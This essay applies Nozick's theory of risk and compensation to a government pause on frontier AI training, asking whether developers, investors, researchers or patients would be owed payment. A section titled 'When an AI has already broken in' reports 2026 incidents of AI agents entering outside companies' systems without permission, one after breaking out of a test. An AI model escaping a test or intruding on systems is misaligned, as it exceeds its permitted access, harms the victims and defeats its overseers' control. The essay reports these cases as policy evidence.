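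If the fear is that an AI system will escape control, training it resembles building and starting the device. The company may still have to decide to run the model, but that is not a decision to do wrong, and the company may be unable to control what happens afterwards. If the fear is that terrorists will use the model to design a weapon, the harm depends on their later choice. Nozick says that his restriction, as he first states it, would protect someone who publishes the plans of banks' alarm systems, because publication harms nobody unless others decide to rob the banks. He leaves open what to do about acts that could have no purpose except helping wrongdoers, but frontier models have many other purposes. A government that followed him probably could not impose a pause merely because criminals might misuse the models.

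Many people will take this as a reason to reject the restriction. Nozick considers a related complaint from a group that expects to be too weak to resist by the time its rival does anything wrong. He answers that it is "not absurd" to make the group wait. That answer is easier to accept for rival protection agencies than for a weapon that could kill millions before anyone found its maker. But a government that fears losing control of AI doesn't have to resolve this question.

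### Why no probability marks the line

A right against every risk, however small, would rule out ordinary life. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of making toast, which has perhaps a one-in-billions chance of starting a fire that kills someone else. An obvious fix is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, a view philosophers sometimes call the Threshold Risk Thesis.

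Nozick could find no principled place for such a threshold, as his example of the stolen penny showed. Probability is continuous, and only zero and one stand out as places to draw the line. If the threshold were zero, making toast would be forbidden, and if it were one, people could play Russian roulette on others. Lowering the threshold as the harm gets worse doesn't help, because someone still has to decide how much expected harm is too much. If we value a life at $10 million, for illustration, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a person is an expected loss of one cent. If imposing an expected loss of a penny violated a person's rights, a training run with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everybody would violate everybody's rights, but making toast would come close to violating someone's too.

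McKerlie (2020), in *Rights and Risk*, thinks Nozick's argument about risk can be answered. On the ordinary view, as he describes it, both the size of a harm and its likelihood matter, so some acts are too dangerous and others are permissible despite some risk of serious harm. Nearly everyone would agree with that, but judging a pause also requires a reason, based on rights, for counting a particular training run as too dangerous or as permissible.

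In a footnote, Nozick suggests that looking for a cutoff probability may be a mistake. A better theory might start from some other feature of risky acts, and might then forbid one act while permitting another with greater expected harm.

One possible test is the value of the activity. Nozick remarks that mines and railways may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette, if the gun has enough chambers, and that a society might permit mines and railways but forbid the roulette because mines and railways are worth more. AI companies would welcome this reasoning, since many people want their products. But somebody has to weigh those products against the danger to people who never agreed to it, and Nozick thinks nobody in a state of nature has the authority to do so. A government may claim that authority, but if it decides by adding up benefits and dangers across the population,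 it is no longer basing its decision on anyone's rights.

Another candidate is reciprocity. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, each gaining the freedom to pursue his own ends in return for bearing the risks that others create. This explains why ordinary motorists don't need everyone's consent. It also counts against frontier training, because a few companies create a danger that the rest of the population does not create for them. Nozick worries that Fried's scheme fails for a child killed by a driver, who has never had the chance to impose risks on anybody, and almost everyone is in the same position with AI.

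Rabinowitz finds two tests in Nozick for when a risk is serious enough to forbid. The first is whether permitting the act would cause public fear that goes uncompensated. The second comes from Nozick's discussion of private punishment. Someone who knows that an act would violate another person's rights unless some condition holds may not do it until he has checked, from the best position feasible, that the condition holds. A man who punishes a suspected thief after consulting tea leaves breaks this rule even if the suspect turns out to be guilty.

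For a training run, the condition would be that the system stays under control. Read strictly, the rule again forbids too much, because no motorist can check beforehand that his journey will hurt nobody. It works better as a way to compare procedures. A company that skips safety tests its competitors carry out is using a worse procedure than the best available, and we can judge this without estimating any probability. Rabinowitz fairly complains that Nozick is vague about which procedure counts as best and how much worse another has to be to break the rule. The deeper difficulty in frontier AI is that if no company knows how to guarantee control, all of them may be using the best procedure available, and comparing them won't show whether it is good enough.

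Nozick lets a protective agency act against a danger that nobody has measured. It may delay a person's attempt to punish its client while it investigates whether his method is reliable. Nozick says it would then seem that the agency must compensate him for any disadvantage the delay causes, and must compensate him fully if his method proves reliable. A pause for safety testing closely resembles such a delay. If the analogy holds, the company whose model proves to have been safe has the strongest claim, but nobody could identify that company until the testing was over.

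### Self-defence above, no ban below, a debt between

One proposal would make compensation depend on the probability of harm. If the risk is high, stopping the training is self-defence and the public owes nothing. If it is very low, a ban is unjustified, so there is no ban to compensate for. Between these extremes, the public may forbid the training but owes compensation. Nozick doesn't make this proposal, but it seems to fit his two main examples, since the roulette player poses a high risk and the driver an intermediate one.

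We can test this with three invented figures for the chance that a single training run kills everyone. In each case, that figure is also each person's own chance of dying from the run.

If a training run has a one in ten chance of causing extinction, it is more than half as dangerous to each person as a turn at Russian roulette with a six-chambered gun. The public may stop the run and, under the proposal, owes no compensation. Nozick's remarks on war give this some support. He says that if one country were spinning a roulette wheel with a 0.025 probability of inflicting the damage of war on another, the threatened country could act in self-defence. A one in ten chance is four times as high, and extinction is worse than war.

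If the chance of harm is one in a thousand, most people would stop a neighbour from exposing them to it if they could. But 999 times out of a thousand, a ban would stop a training run that would have done no harm. The company is then in the same position as the driver, and the public would owe it compensation for any disadvantage the ban caused. If the chance is one in a billion, the run is about as dangerous to each person as a neighbour making toast, and nobody may forbid it.

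Each verdict is plausible on its own, but the thresholds between them cause a problem. If the upper threshold were one in fifty, a company whose run carried a risk of one in sixty could claim compensation, while a company at one in forty could claim nothing. The whole debt would depend on a difference that no one can measure. A payment that shrank gradually as the risk rose would avoid this sudden drop. It would also make Nozick's image of compensation as the resultant of opposing forces more concrete, because the argument that a person might never have hurt anyone weakens as his act becomes more dangerous. Nozick never adjusts the payment in this way.

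He also doesn't say that the debt disappears at high risk. His final wording covers acts that "only might" harm others, which includes every risk short of certainty. He says that a society that detained people because it predicted they would be highly dangerous might have to house them somewhere with resort hotels. He also says that anyone may stop the man with the tea leaves in self-defence, although he thinks that independents whose methods the agency forbids have a claim to compensation. So he thinks a person can act in self-defence and still owe something. The upper part of the proposal therefore amends his view. The amendment is appealing because people in serious danger of death shouldn't have to buy their safety, but it needs a defence that Nozick doesn't supply.

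The lower edge is hard to apply when an act endangers many people. Nozick measures the expected harm to each person separately, and he denies that a group has any rights beyond those of its members. If nobody may forbid an act that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing him, it is hard to see how eight billion people could forbid a training run that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing them all. Yet the expected number of deaths from that run is about 8,000, and a government would surely be right to take it more seriously than an act that threatened one person. The government could lower the edge as the number of people at risk grows, but that means adding up harms across people, which Nozick's theory is meant to prevent.

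### What experts think the risk is

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement gives no probability of extinction, and estimates from the best-known surveys differ widely.

Grace and colleagues reported the larger of two important studies in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023 they surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, roughly 15 per cent of those contacted. They used different wordings to ask how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5 per cent for two of the wordings and 10 per cent for one that asked specifically about human inability to control AI. The means were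 higher, between about 14 and 19 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures. Since most of those contacted did not reply, the sample may lean towards people with strong views.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Over several months the participants made forecasts, read each other's reasons and tried to change each other's minds. The median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. The discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer together.

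Both studies are older than the incidents of 2026, and neither team asked about a single training run. If the total risk is 5 per cent, spread equally across 500 large runs, each run carries a risk of about one in 10,000. The industry as a whole would then be twice as dangerous as Nozick's roulette wheel, but any one run would be far less dangerous than the wheel. Nozick lets people act when small risks add up to a dangerous total. If they paused every run above a stated level, they would not have to choose which companies may continue, though he might think such a pause stricter than necessary.

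Under the three-part proposal, a judge who believed the superforecasters would probably conclude that the public owes compensation for a pause. A judge who believed the researchers' median answer about loss of control would call the same pause self-defence and award nothing. Insurers can consult accident records for drivers with epilepsy, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which judge was right. This is a strong reason to keep Nozick's own arrangement, in which the amount owed depends on the disadvantage the ban causes. The estimates would then matter only for deciding whether the ban is justified. That would still be hard to decide, but a small change in an estimate would no longer eliminate all the compensation owed.

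### When an AI has already broken in

In 2026, AI agents entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission, in the best-known case after breaking out of a test. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* treats current AIs' ability to hack into technology companies' secure systems as a reason to slow down, though it grants that they are not yet willing or able to do something like disable a regional power grid. These incidents make it much harder to dismiss loss of control as purely hypothetical. But they don't show how likely a catastrophe is, because a system that can escape from a test may still be unable to kill anyone.

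The principle of compensation does not cover the intrusions themselves. Training the next model might harm someone, but an agent that has entered another company's system has already crossed a boundary, and its developer owes the victim compensation even if the developer never intended the intrusion. Nozick lets people pay for accidental crossings afterwards, because nobody can get a victim's consent to an accident in advance.

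*Is the Risk–Liability Theory* sets out the ideas that people have a right not to be exposed to certain kinds of risk, and that someone who infringes a right and thereby causes harm has a duty to compensate. An agent that tests a company's defences and fails to get in may infringe the right against risk, but it causes little or no harm. An agent that succeeds may leave its victim with the cost of finding out what it did and repairing the damage. Nozick would also count the victim's trouble in pursuing the claim, since he says compensation should cover involvement in the process of compensation as well as the act. Amodei judged the economic damage from the July attack to be minimal. If he is right, the developer still owes the victim compensation, but only a small amount.

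LawAI points out that liability matters so much for third parties because they have no contract with the developer and, unlike harmed customers, can't take their business elsewhere. An article in Noema proposes extending liability further. No developer could pay for a catastrophe too large to insure, so if its system caused a smaller harm of a related kind, the developer would also be liable for having risked the catastrophe. In Nozick's scheme this extra sum would be a payment for exposing people to risk. Everyone in danger would be entitled to it, not only the organisation whose system the agent entered.

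A developer can therefore owe money to the victims of an intrusion and still have a claim to compensation when the government stops its next model. A government may punish a company for breaking the law, and it owes the company nothing if the punishment is deserved. But a pause across the industry also stops companies whose agents never broke into anything, so the government can't justify it to them as a penalty. The government can use the incidents as evidence of what similar systems may do, much as Nozick allows a person's past crimes to be part of the evidence for predicting his conduct.

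The word "only" in Nozick's principle would produce an odd result if every large training run ended with agents entering somebody's system without permission. A minor boundary crossing would then be practically certain, and the government could apparently forbid the run on that ground without compensating the company. But if it forbade the same run because it might kill everyone, it could owe the company money.

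Rabinowitz found a similar oddity in a case where a man can save his house from termites only with a chemical that is certain to kill his neighbour's tomatoes. Nozick seems to require the man to buy the neighbour's consent beforehand, at whatever price they agree. But if the chemical might kill the tomatoes but might not, the neighbour could forbid it only when the risk was serious, and would have to compensate the man for any disadvantage the ban caused him. Rabinowitz sees no compelling reason in Nozick for treating the two cases so differently, and it is hard to find one.

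Small losses that a developer could easily pay for are a poor reason to ban all its work without compensating it, even if those losses are certain. The government could instead require developers to contain their agents during testing and to pay for any damage if containment fails. Under this rule, a company would have to stop training only if it could not contain its agents, and it could resume once it learned how.

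## Whether developers, investors and employees would be disadvantaged

The manufacturer with the dangerous process is the Nozick example that most resembles an AI company. His neighbours may forbid the process without compensating him, because he has other profitable processes and so the ban does not disadvantage him.

That verdict depends on whether the manufacturer's income is compared with what he would have earned without the ban or with what other people earn. Suppose the dangerous process would earn him $10 million a year, while his safe process and his competitors' processes each earn $4 million. The ban makes him $6 million a year worse off than he would have been, but it does not put him behind anybody else, so his neighbours owe him nothing. If a ban hurts someone in both ways, Nozick says, his neighbours owe him compensation only for the part of the loss that disadvantages him.

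Nozick allows an exception if the dangerous process is the only way the man can earn a living. In that case, "perhaps" his neighbours should compensate him, because other people can earn a living and he no longer can. Nozick calls this supposition extravagant, and it probably is for a manufacturer, but it is less so for a company that only trains frontier models.

### What counts as the normal situation

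Nozick never supplied the theory of disadvantage that he admitted he lacked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he neither developed the book's views further nor replied to its critics. Rabinowitz asks whether the normal situation is some average of well-being in a person's society. If so, it would fall whenever many poor people moved in, and a ban that had disadvantaged someone might no longer do so. Rabinowitz also asks what a person can claim if he was already below the normal situation and took up the risky activity to reach it, which Nozick doesn't address.

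Whether an AI ban would disadvantage someone depends largely on whom they are compared with. The owners of a frontier company would still be richer than the average citizen after almost any ban, so under that comparison the public would owe them nothing. Compared with the owners of other frontier companies, they would be disadvantaged only if those companies went on training.

In a footnote, Nozick suggests that a disadvantaged person may be one who is hampered, compared with others, in certain activities. He also says the protective agency owes nothing to independents who could buy protection without being disadvantaged by the expense. Rabinowitz reads the driving case the same way, so that a rich man with epilepsy who can easily afford a chauffeur has no claim to compensation. The test that best fits these cases is whether a person can still do the ordinary things other people do, such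 as earning a living or getting about, with the means he has left, however much he has lost.

Rabinowitz thinks this is unfair to the rich. In his example, a factory owner loses his factory and must "simply take this change of fortune in stride" because a man with his business skills can find a job elsewhere. The result is harsh, but if the neighbours had to protect his whole fortune, they would have to pay more for their safety when the factory was more profitable, and it is hard to see why they should.

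### A large company with products to sell

Anthropic is an example of this for a large developer. It had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The loss makes the company look much weaker than it is. Mowshowitz (thezvi) explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, because the shares had risen in value. He puts the company's cash at $131 billion before it sold shares to the public.

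A company like this could argue that a pause would take away its whole business, not just its best process. It has signed contracts on the assumption that it will keep building larger models. Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion. One of them, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also claims, on Mowshowitz's reading, that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get AI systems to build their own successors. A pause could stop that work while Anthropic still had to pay for the computing capacity.

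The argument fails for a pause on training above a stated level, because the company could keep selling its existing models and use its rented computers to run them. If the pause also bound its main rivals, none of them could win its customers with a much better model. The company would then be in the manufacturer's position, and the public would owe it nothing, even if its shares lost most of their value.

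However, Nozick says that compensation for minor prohibitions might be easy to provide, and that perhaps the public should provide it even when nobody is disadvantaged. He doesn't explain why. The remark seems to concern small inconveniences, and a company's losses from waiting two months to use a new model would hardly be easy to compensate.

A pause could also cover models already on sale. If the stated level were low enough to remove everything a company sold, the company would no longer have other profitable processes and would be in much the same position as one that had never sold anything.

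### A start-up that only trains frontier models

A start-up with no product and no revenue resembles the man whose only livelihood is the dangerous process. Even a short pause could close it permanently, because its money might run out and its staff leave within six months. When the ban ended, the large companies would resume without it.

Nozick's exception, however, concerns a person who cannot earn a living, so it does not apply to a company itself. Nozick argues that nobody may be sacrificed for the good of society because there is no social entity with a good of its own, only "different individual people, with their own individual lives". The same reasoning applies to a company. Any loss to the start-up falls on its founders, shareholders or employees, and the question is whether the ban disadvantages any of them.

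Letting companies themselves claim under the exception would also let them create claims by restructuring. A large developer could move its frontier training into a subsidiary that did nothing else. The public would then owe the subsidiary compensation for the loss of its only business, although it would have owed the parent nothing before the move. This change should not create a debt, because it would alter who signed the contracts without making anybody poorer.

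Most founders would then have no claim. Someone who can start a frontier laboratory can usually earn a living making other software, and is no worse off than Rabinowitz's factory owner. But a founder may have put her savings into the company and personally guaranteed its debts. If the pause leaves her unable to pay for ordinary things, it disadvantages her, and the exception supports a payment. That payment would be enough to restore her to an ordinary life, but it would not replace the fortune she might have made, since most people never had the chance to make one.

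### Shareholders and lenders to data centres

Shareholders can argue that they own the company the government has stopped, so they bear the loss when its value falls. Some never chose to invest in AI, because a pension fund bought the shares for them.

A pause would lower the value of shareholders' stock, but they would keep all their shares. Under Nozick's principle, this is a clear case of being worse off without being disadvantaged. By contrast, Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government take half the stock of major AI firms, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, calls "a pretty obvious case of confiscation".

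The difficult case is a retired man who has all his savings in one AI company and cannot pay his rent after the pause. He has fallen below the normal situation. If the company's conduct counts as its owners' conduct, the ban applies to him as an owner, and he may have a claim to compensation. But people who put their savings into a chain of shops that fails get no compensation, so the risk of losing an investment might itself be part of the normal situation. Nozick's text does not settle whether the man is owed anything. Shareholders who can absorb the loss are clearly not disadvantaged.

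Lenders have a weaker case. Suppose a bank lends money to build a data centre, and the borrower repays the loan with rent from an AI company. If the pause ruins the AI company, the bank may not be repaid, even though it lent for a lawful purpose and never trained a model. But the pause does not forbid the bank to do anything, and Nozick's principle protects people disadvantaged by "being forbidden". The bank also charges interest partly to cover the risk that a borrower will fail, and it can usually sell or rent out the building, since existing models still need somewhere to run. If the AI company survives, it must keep paying rent, so the company bears the loss.

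If the public owed the bank for this kind of loss, it would also owe the firms that supplied the site with power and equipment, and those firms' lenders. Nozick does not support such a chain of claims.

### Researchers and the people who work beside them

A ban on training forbids researchers to do their own work, which gives them a much more direct claim than the bank has. They also have livings to earn, and a researcher may have spent ten years learning a skill that no employer can lawfully use while the pause lasts. If the pause has no fixed end, she can't tell whether to wait or to retrain, and her knowledge may go out of date in the meantime.

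Most such researchers would still find work. They could improve models below the stated level, write other software or move to safety research, which Amodei's proposed law would exempt from its waiting periods. Many would earn less than before but still more than most people. Nozick's principle doesn't require compensating them for the lost income.

Some employees would say that money isn't what matters to them, because they want to spend their lives doing frontier research. Handfield discusses an independent with a similar complaint, who "ardently loves the thrill of hunting down" people who have wronged him. The protective agency forbids the hunt and gives him its own protection instead. He has lost something he valued very much, but Nozick does not count him as disadvantaged. Handfield infers that disadvantage is objective and doesn't depend on how much a particular person cares about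 what he has lost.

Handfield tries to defend such a measure by asking how easily other things can replace the benefit a right provides. If a right is valuable mainly for the income it brings, money can replace that benefit, so he thinks it is usually fair to pay a standard amount for the right's loss. He admits that he has no entirely satisfactory answer to someone who says that nothing else will do. His best reply is that a debtor could not keep his creditor's money by claiming a sentimental attachment to the banknotes. This reply works better against a shareholder than a researcher, because money can replace a share much more easily than a vocation. Still, Nozick's treatment of the independents leaves little room for compensating a well-paid researcher who misses her work.

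The exception for a sole livelihood would apply to a few people. Someone who could find no other job, or whose right to remain in the country depended on her current one, would be unable to live as others do. The public would owe her enough to live normally until she found work or the pause ended.

The principle gives nothing to some of the people whom a pause might hurt most. If a laboratory closes its canteen, the cook may be unable to pay his rent, but nobody has forbidden him to cook. A researcher there has been forbidden to do her job but can easily pay her rent. Read literally, the principle compensates only people who are both forbidden to do something and disadvantaged by the prohibition, so it covers neither of them. One could extend it to everyone whose job depended on the forbidden activity, but the bank depended on that activity too, so it would again have a claim. A government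 might well help the cook for other reasons, but Nozick's minimal state could not tax people to do so unless it owed him compensation.

### Pauses that stop some developers and not others

The manufacturer's competitors are allowed to keep their best processes because those processes are safe. Nozick's verdict on the manufacturer therefore doesn't settle the case of a pause that stops one developer while others carry on with equally dangerous training.

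A limit on computing power might fit his case fairly well. If only very large training runs are dangerous, companies below the limit resemble the competitors with safe processes, and those above it can't complain that others may continue. But if a rival found a way to build an equally capable model with half the computing power, it could lawfully do what the larger company may not. The pause would then hamper the larger company with no difference in danger to justify it.

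Whether the larger company is disadvantaged by having to stop while its rival continues depends on what its situation is compared with. If its owners and staff can all still earn a living, they are owed nothing under the test that fits Nozick's other cases. They can still fairly complain about where the government drew the line, but the obvious remedy is to extend the pause to the rival rather than pay the larger company for being the only one to stop.

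A pause in a single country can't be repaired in this way, because the government has no power over developers abroad. Domestic companies might lose customers for good during a six-month ban. If "others" includes foreign competitors, the domestic companies are certainly hampered. But Nozick seems to have a person's own society in mind, since he says that a ban on driving disadvantages someone "in our automobile-dependent society". Compared with their fellow citizens, the companies' owners would be doing well, so this reading again favours the public.

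Nozick expects people to give up a ban when it would benefit them less than it disadvantaged those it restrained. This test counts against a one-country pause more heavily than the claim to compensation does. A country that stopped alone would still face the danger from any models trained elsewhere, so its citizens would gain less safety than under an international agreement, and its developers would lose more. That is another reason to prefer LawAI's proposed deal with China on pacing to a purely national ban. Anthropic takes a similar view of its own restraint. According to Mowshowitz, it is willing to accept embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but wants any slowdown to cover the whole industry.

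The American controls on two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 were more selective still, because they bound only one company. Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* recounts that Anthropic said it had no realistic way to check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off everywhere. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, the Commerce Department's letter lifting the controls reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department set no criteria for doing so and no standard for other companies, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could predict whether they would face controls in future.

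Selective bans also invite bad motives. Nozick allows the small payment for disadvantages only when the people who impose a ban gain nothing from it except a lower chance that someone will cross their boundaries. Rabinowitz imagines people who forbid private punishment partly to attract new industry to the area, and concludes that Nozick must apparently allow additional compensation, though Nozick never says how much. By the same reasoning, if a government stopped one AI company partly so that a favoured rival could take its customers, the company might have a claim to compensation even if it was not disadvantaged, because part of the ban's purpose would have nothing to do with safety.

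A pause that bound every developer would remove these complaints. But because Nozick measures disadvantage by comparison with other people, a government could, oddly, owe less by making a ban broader than safety required. If it banned only people with epilepsy from driving, it would owe them compensation, because everyone else could still drive. If it banned everybody, it would apparently owe nothing, because no one would be hampered compared with anyone else, even though far more people would be unable to drive. AI developers have some protection against this, because nobody proposes to stop all other kinds of work. Even under a universal pause, a founder who could no longer earn a living would be worse off than people in other trades.

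### Investors who relied on the law

Investors have a deeper objection to Nozick's comparison. They put their money into frontier AI when training was legal, and they planned around the law as it stood. Suppose that two people each had $500,000, and that one kept it in a bank while the other bought shares in an AI company that then lost half their value in a pause. Nozick's test asks whether the second person can still live normally. If she can, it disregards the $250,000, which is exactly what she is complaining about. (When such a loss counts as a taking in US law is a separate matter, on which companies already go to court, as xAI did over a law on disclosing training data, according to Lawfare.)

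One of Nozick's reasons for opposing a general permission to cross people's boundaries is that it burdens people to know that their plans and expectations "are liable to being thwarted arbitrarily". An investor could object to a ban on the same ground. But a pause that responds to a serious danger is not arbitrary, and Nozick never says that a plan deserves protection merely because someone made it before others became afraid. Rabinowitz considers whether it should matter that a factory was there before its frightened neighbours arrived. He cannot see how Nozick could allow this to matter, because any argument for protecting whoever came first would appeal to the good consequences of such a rule. But one may simply think it unfair to change the rules on people who have committed their savings. Even so, nothing in the principle of compensation requires that they be compensated for this unfairness.

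A defender of the pause can also reply that investors had plenty of warning. The open letter of March 2023 asked governments to impose a moratorium, and by the autumn of 2026 the companies were issuing their own warnings. On 26 October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document in which a US company describes its business and risks before selling shares to the public. According to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The list of risks took up nearly a third of the 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The article quoted David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace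 safety". LawAI notes that by then Anthropic had also disclosed four cases in which its models entered outside systems without permission.

Anyone who bought shares after all this could hardly be surprised by a pause. If they thought a pause was likely, they also paid less for the shares, so compensating them afterwards would pay them twice for the same risk.

The reply is weaker for people who invested earlier. Anthropic was founded in 2021, two years before the open letter. Its first backers have probably made very large gains. That makes their position less sympathetic, but it does not show that anyone warned them.

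Warning investors that AI is dangerous is also different from warning them that the government might ban it. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly give a long list of risks, so investors may learn to skim them. Mowshowitz, who read the relevant parts of the filing closely, found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger. An investor could have read the whole document and concluded that the business was risky without expecting the government to stop it.

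The US government had also given investors reason to think that it would not intervene. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and, as Harmonious Discourse points out, expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The controls on Anthropic's models came ten days later. Someone who invested in the first week of June had relied on the government's word, but that defence was much less convincing for anyone who invested after the controls.

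Even full warning of a pause would remove only the complaint that it upset people's expectations. Suppose the government tells a man with epilepsy, on the day he buys a car, that it may soon forbid him to drive. When the ban comes, he can't say it surprised him, but Nozick's principle still gives him a claim to compensation because he can't get to work. Likewise, a founder whom the pause leaves without a living keeps her claim even if she read every warning. A lack of warning also wouldn't give a rich investor a claim under the principle.

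## Whether patients and other expected beneficiaries are owed anything

A pause could also hurt people who have never worked for an AI company or owned shares in one. If more capable AI would speed up medical research, some people who are ill now may die because a pause delayed that research.

Anna and Ben are hypothetical patients. Anna has motor neurone disease, which gradually paralyses and kills. She hopes that scientists will find a treatment using more capable AI systems, but doesn't expect to use those systems herself. Ben has an illness that his doctors can't identify, and he pays for an AI service that suggests diagnoses for them to check. The pause forbids him to keep using it. Nozick's principle protects people whom a ban disadvantages by forbidding them to act, so on a plain reading Ben may have a claim to compensation, but Anna has none.

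A pause that covered only training would leave Ben's service running, but one that also covered models already in use would put patients in his position. Under the American export controls of June 2026, a foreign patient who relied on one of the two Anthropic models would have been in that position. An American patient would have lost the same help, although nobody had forbidden him to use the models.

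### The driver's passengers

Suppose the man with epilepsy drives his mother to hospital every week. The ban stops him from driving but doesn't forbid her to travel, so she gets nothing under the principle. In a town this hardly matters, because she can ride with him if the public pays for his taxis, and otherwise she can ask a neighbour for a lift.

In a remote village with no taxis and no other driver, she misses her treatment. She has then lost at least as much as her son, and for the same reason, other people's safety. If the law had instead forbidden anyone to ride in a car driven by a person with epilepsy, she would be under a ban herself and could make a claim, although she would be stuck at home as before.

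It is hard to believe that the public's debt to her depends on the law's wording. Nozick stopped classifying acts by their descriptions because one act can be described in many ways, and the same problem arises in describing who is under a ban. A modest repair, which Nozick doesn't propose, would be to let the principle cover both parties to any dealing that the ban makes unlawful, so that it protects the passenger as well as the driver and the customer as well as the company. This would cover Ben and perhaps the American patient, whose supplier stopped serving him to comply with the order. It would still leave out the laboratory's cook and its bank, because cooking and lending remain lawful.

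Ben must also show that the ban disadvantages him compared with other people, who can't use the service either. A ban on crutches would also apply to everyone, but it would hamper only people who need them to walk. Nozick leaves open the case of someone who, like Ben, was already worse off than most people before the ban, but the crutches example suggests that a rule that applies to everyone can still disadvantage someone in that position.

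### A cure that nobody has

Anna's case is much weaker, first because libertarians deny that she has a right to what other people might have produced. Nozick says in a footnote that a right to life is not a right to whatever one needs to live, because other people may have rights over those things. If Anna had a right to a treatment, someone would have to do the research whether they wanted to or not.

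Nozick makes a related point with the example of a medical researcher who synthesises a treatment for a disease and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The example comes from his discussion of the Lockean proviso, a condition he adapts from John Locke, under which, roughly, nobody may take unowned things if doing so leaves others worse off. Nozick thinks the researcher satisfies the proviso because he used chemicals that are easy to get, and so has not deprived the patients of anything they would otherwise have had. Nozick compares him to the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation, who doesn't wrong her patients by eating ordinary food to stay alive.

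The researcher is willing to sell at some price, but the reasoning also covers one who won't sell at all, since his patients are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. For the same reason, Anna has no complaint against an AI company that chooses not to work on medicine, or against a scientist who retires early.

The pause also doesn't make her worse off relative to anyone else. Everyone with motor neurone disease lacks the cure she is hoping for. She is worse off than healthy people, but the disease had made her so before the pause began.

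Finally, her hope depends on many decisions that other people were free to make differently. A company has to build the model, and scientists have to use it on her disease rather than another. Somebody has to pay for trials of whatever they find, and the drug has to work and reach her in time. If losing a chance at such a drug were enough for a claim, a city that refused permission for a new laboratory would owe something to every patient its scientists might have helped.

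### Stopping a willing seller

The example of the medical researcher helps defenders of a pause less than it seems to, because the researcher declines to sell his own drug, whereas a pause stops willing sellers from dealing with willing buyers.

Nozick identifies unproductive exchanges partly by comparing them with a world in which the other party doesn't exist, and the same comparison distinguishes the researcher from the people who imposed the pause. The researcher's patients would be just as ill if he had never existed, but without the people who imposed the pause, the company would have carried on and Anna might have received a treatment. So they may have made her worse off in a way that the researcher did not. The researcher's right to set his own terms also doesn't give anyone else a right to stop him selling.

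Suppose a gunman at the door of an operating theatre keeps out a surgeon who is willing to save a patient. He surely wrongs the patient as well as the surgeon. If the surgeon alone had a complaint, he could settle the matter by paying her fee. Under American tort law, too, someone who intentionally prevents another person from giving aid necessary to avert physical harm can be liable to the person who needed it.

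The gunman has no good reason for what he does. Suppose instead that the police close the hospital because it may collapse onto the street. They are right to close it, but the patient may die as a result. Much like the driver, she then bears a loss so that others can be safer. Nobody may ever know whether the operation would have worked, but if it would have saved her, she has the same complaint as the harmless driver, and her loss is far greater.

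This argument is convincing when a surgeon is ready to treat a patient and someone keeps the surgeon out. Ben is close to that patient's position because his service exists and its owner wants to supply it. Anna would be too if a company had found a working drug with a frontier model and the pause forbade it to use the model to make more of it. But if nobody has trained the model yet, there is no existing treatment for the pause to block. It seems most reasonable to limit the argument to cases where a particular service or treatment exists and someone would have supplied it.

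Nozick does give some weight to a loss like Anna's, however. Shortly after his medical researcher example, he describes a person who finds a substance in a remote place, discovers that it treats a disease and takes the whole supply. Nobody is worse off at first, but as time passes it becomes likelier that someone else would have found it. Nozick thinks this might limit the finder's rights, for example by restricting his power to leave the substance to his heirs. He similarly suggests that patents should last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the invention themselves. So he thinks it can matter that people are missing something they would have had by now.

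In both cases he limits how long the owner's control may last, and he doesn't propose paying the people who went without. If we carry this over to a pause, Anna gets no money, but she has a reason to insist on an end date.

### Dying patients and experimental drugs

American courts have considered a dispute much like Ben's. Abigail Burroughs died of cancer in 2001, aged 21, after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctors thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines in the United States. The group argued that terminally ill patients with no approved treatment left had a constitutional right to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of human trials, if the manufacturers were willing to sell.

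In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach*, a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the argument in 2006 by two votes to one. The full court rejected it in 2007 by eight votes to two, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

The law forbade companies to distribute unapproved drugs but didn't forbid patients to take them, so patients were in the same position as the driver's mother. The Alliance still claimed a right on the patients' behalf, and the court decided that claim on its merits.

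The Alliance relied on both the tort of preventing a rescue and self-defence. The majority answered that a drug at this stage has passed only an early test, mainly of safety, and that nobody has shown it to be effective, so it can't count as necessary to save anyone's life. Judge Judith Rogers replied in dissent that the right at stake was the right to try to save one's own life.

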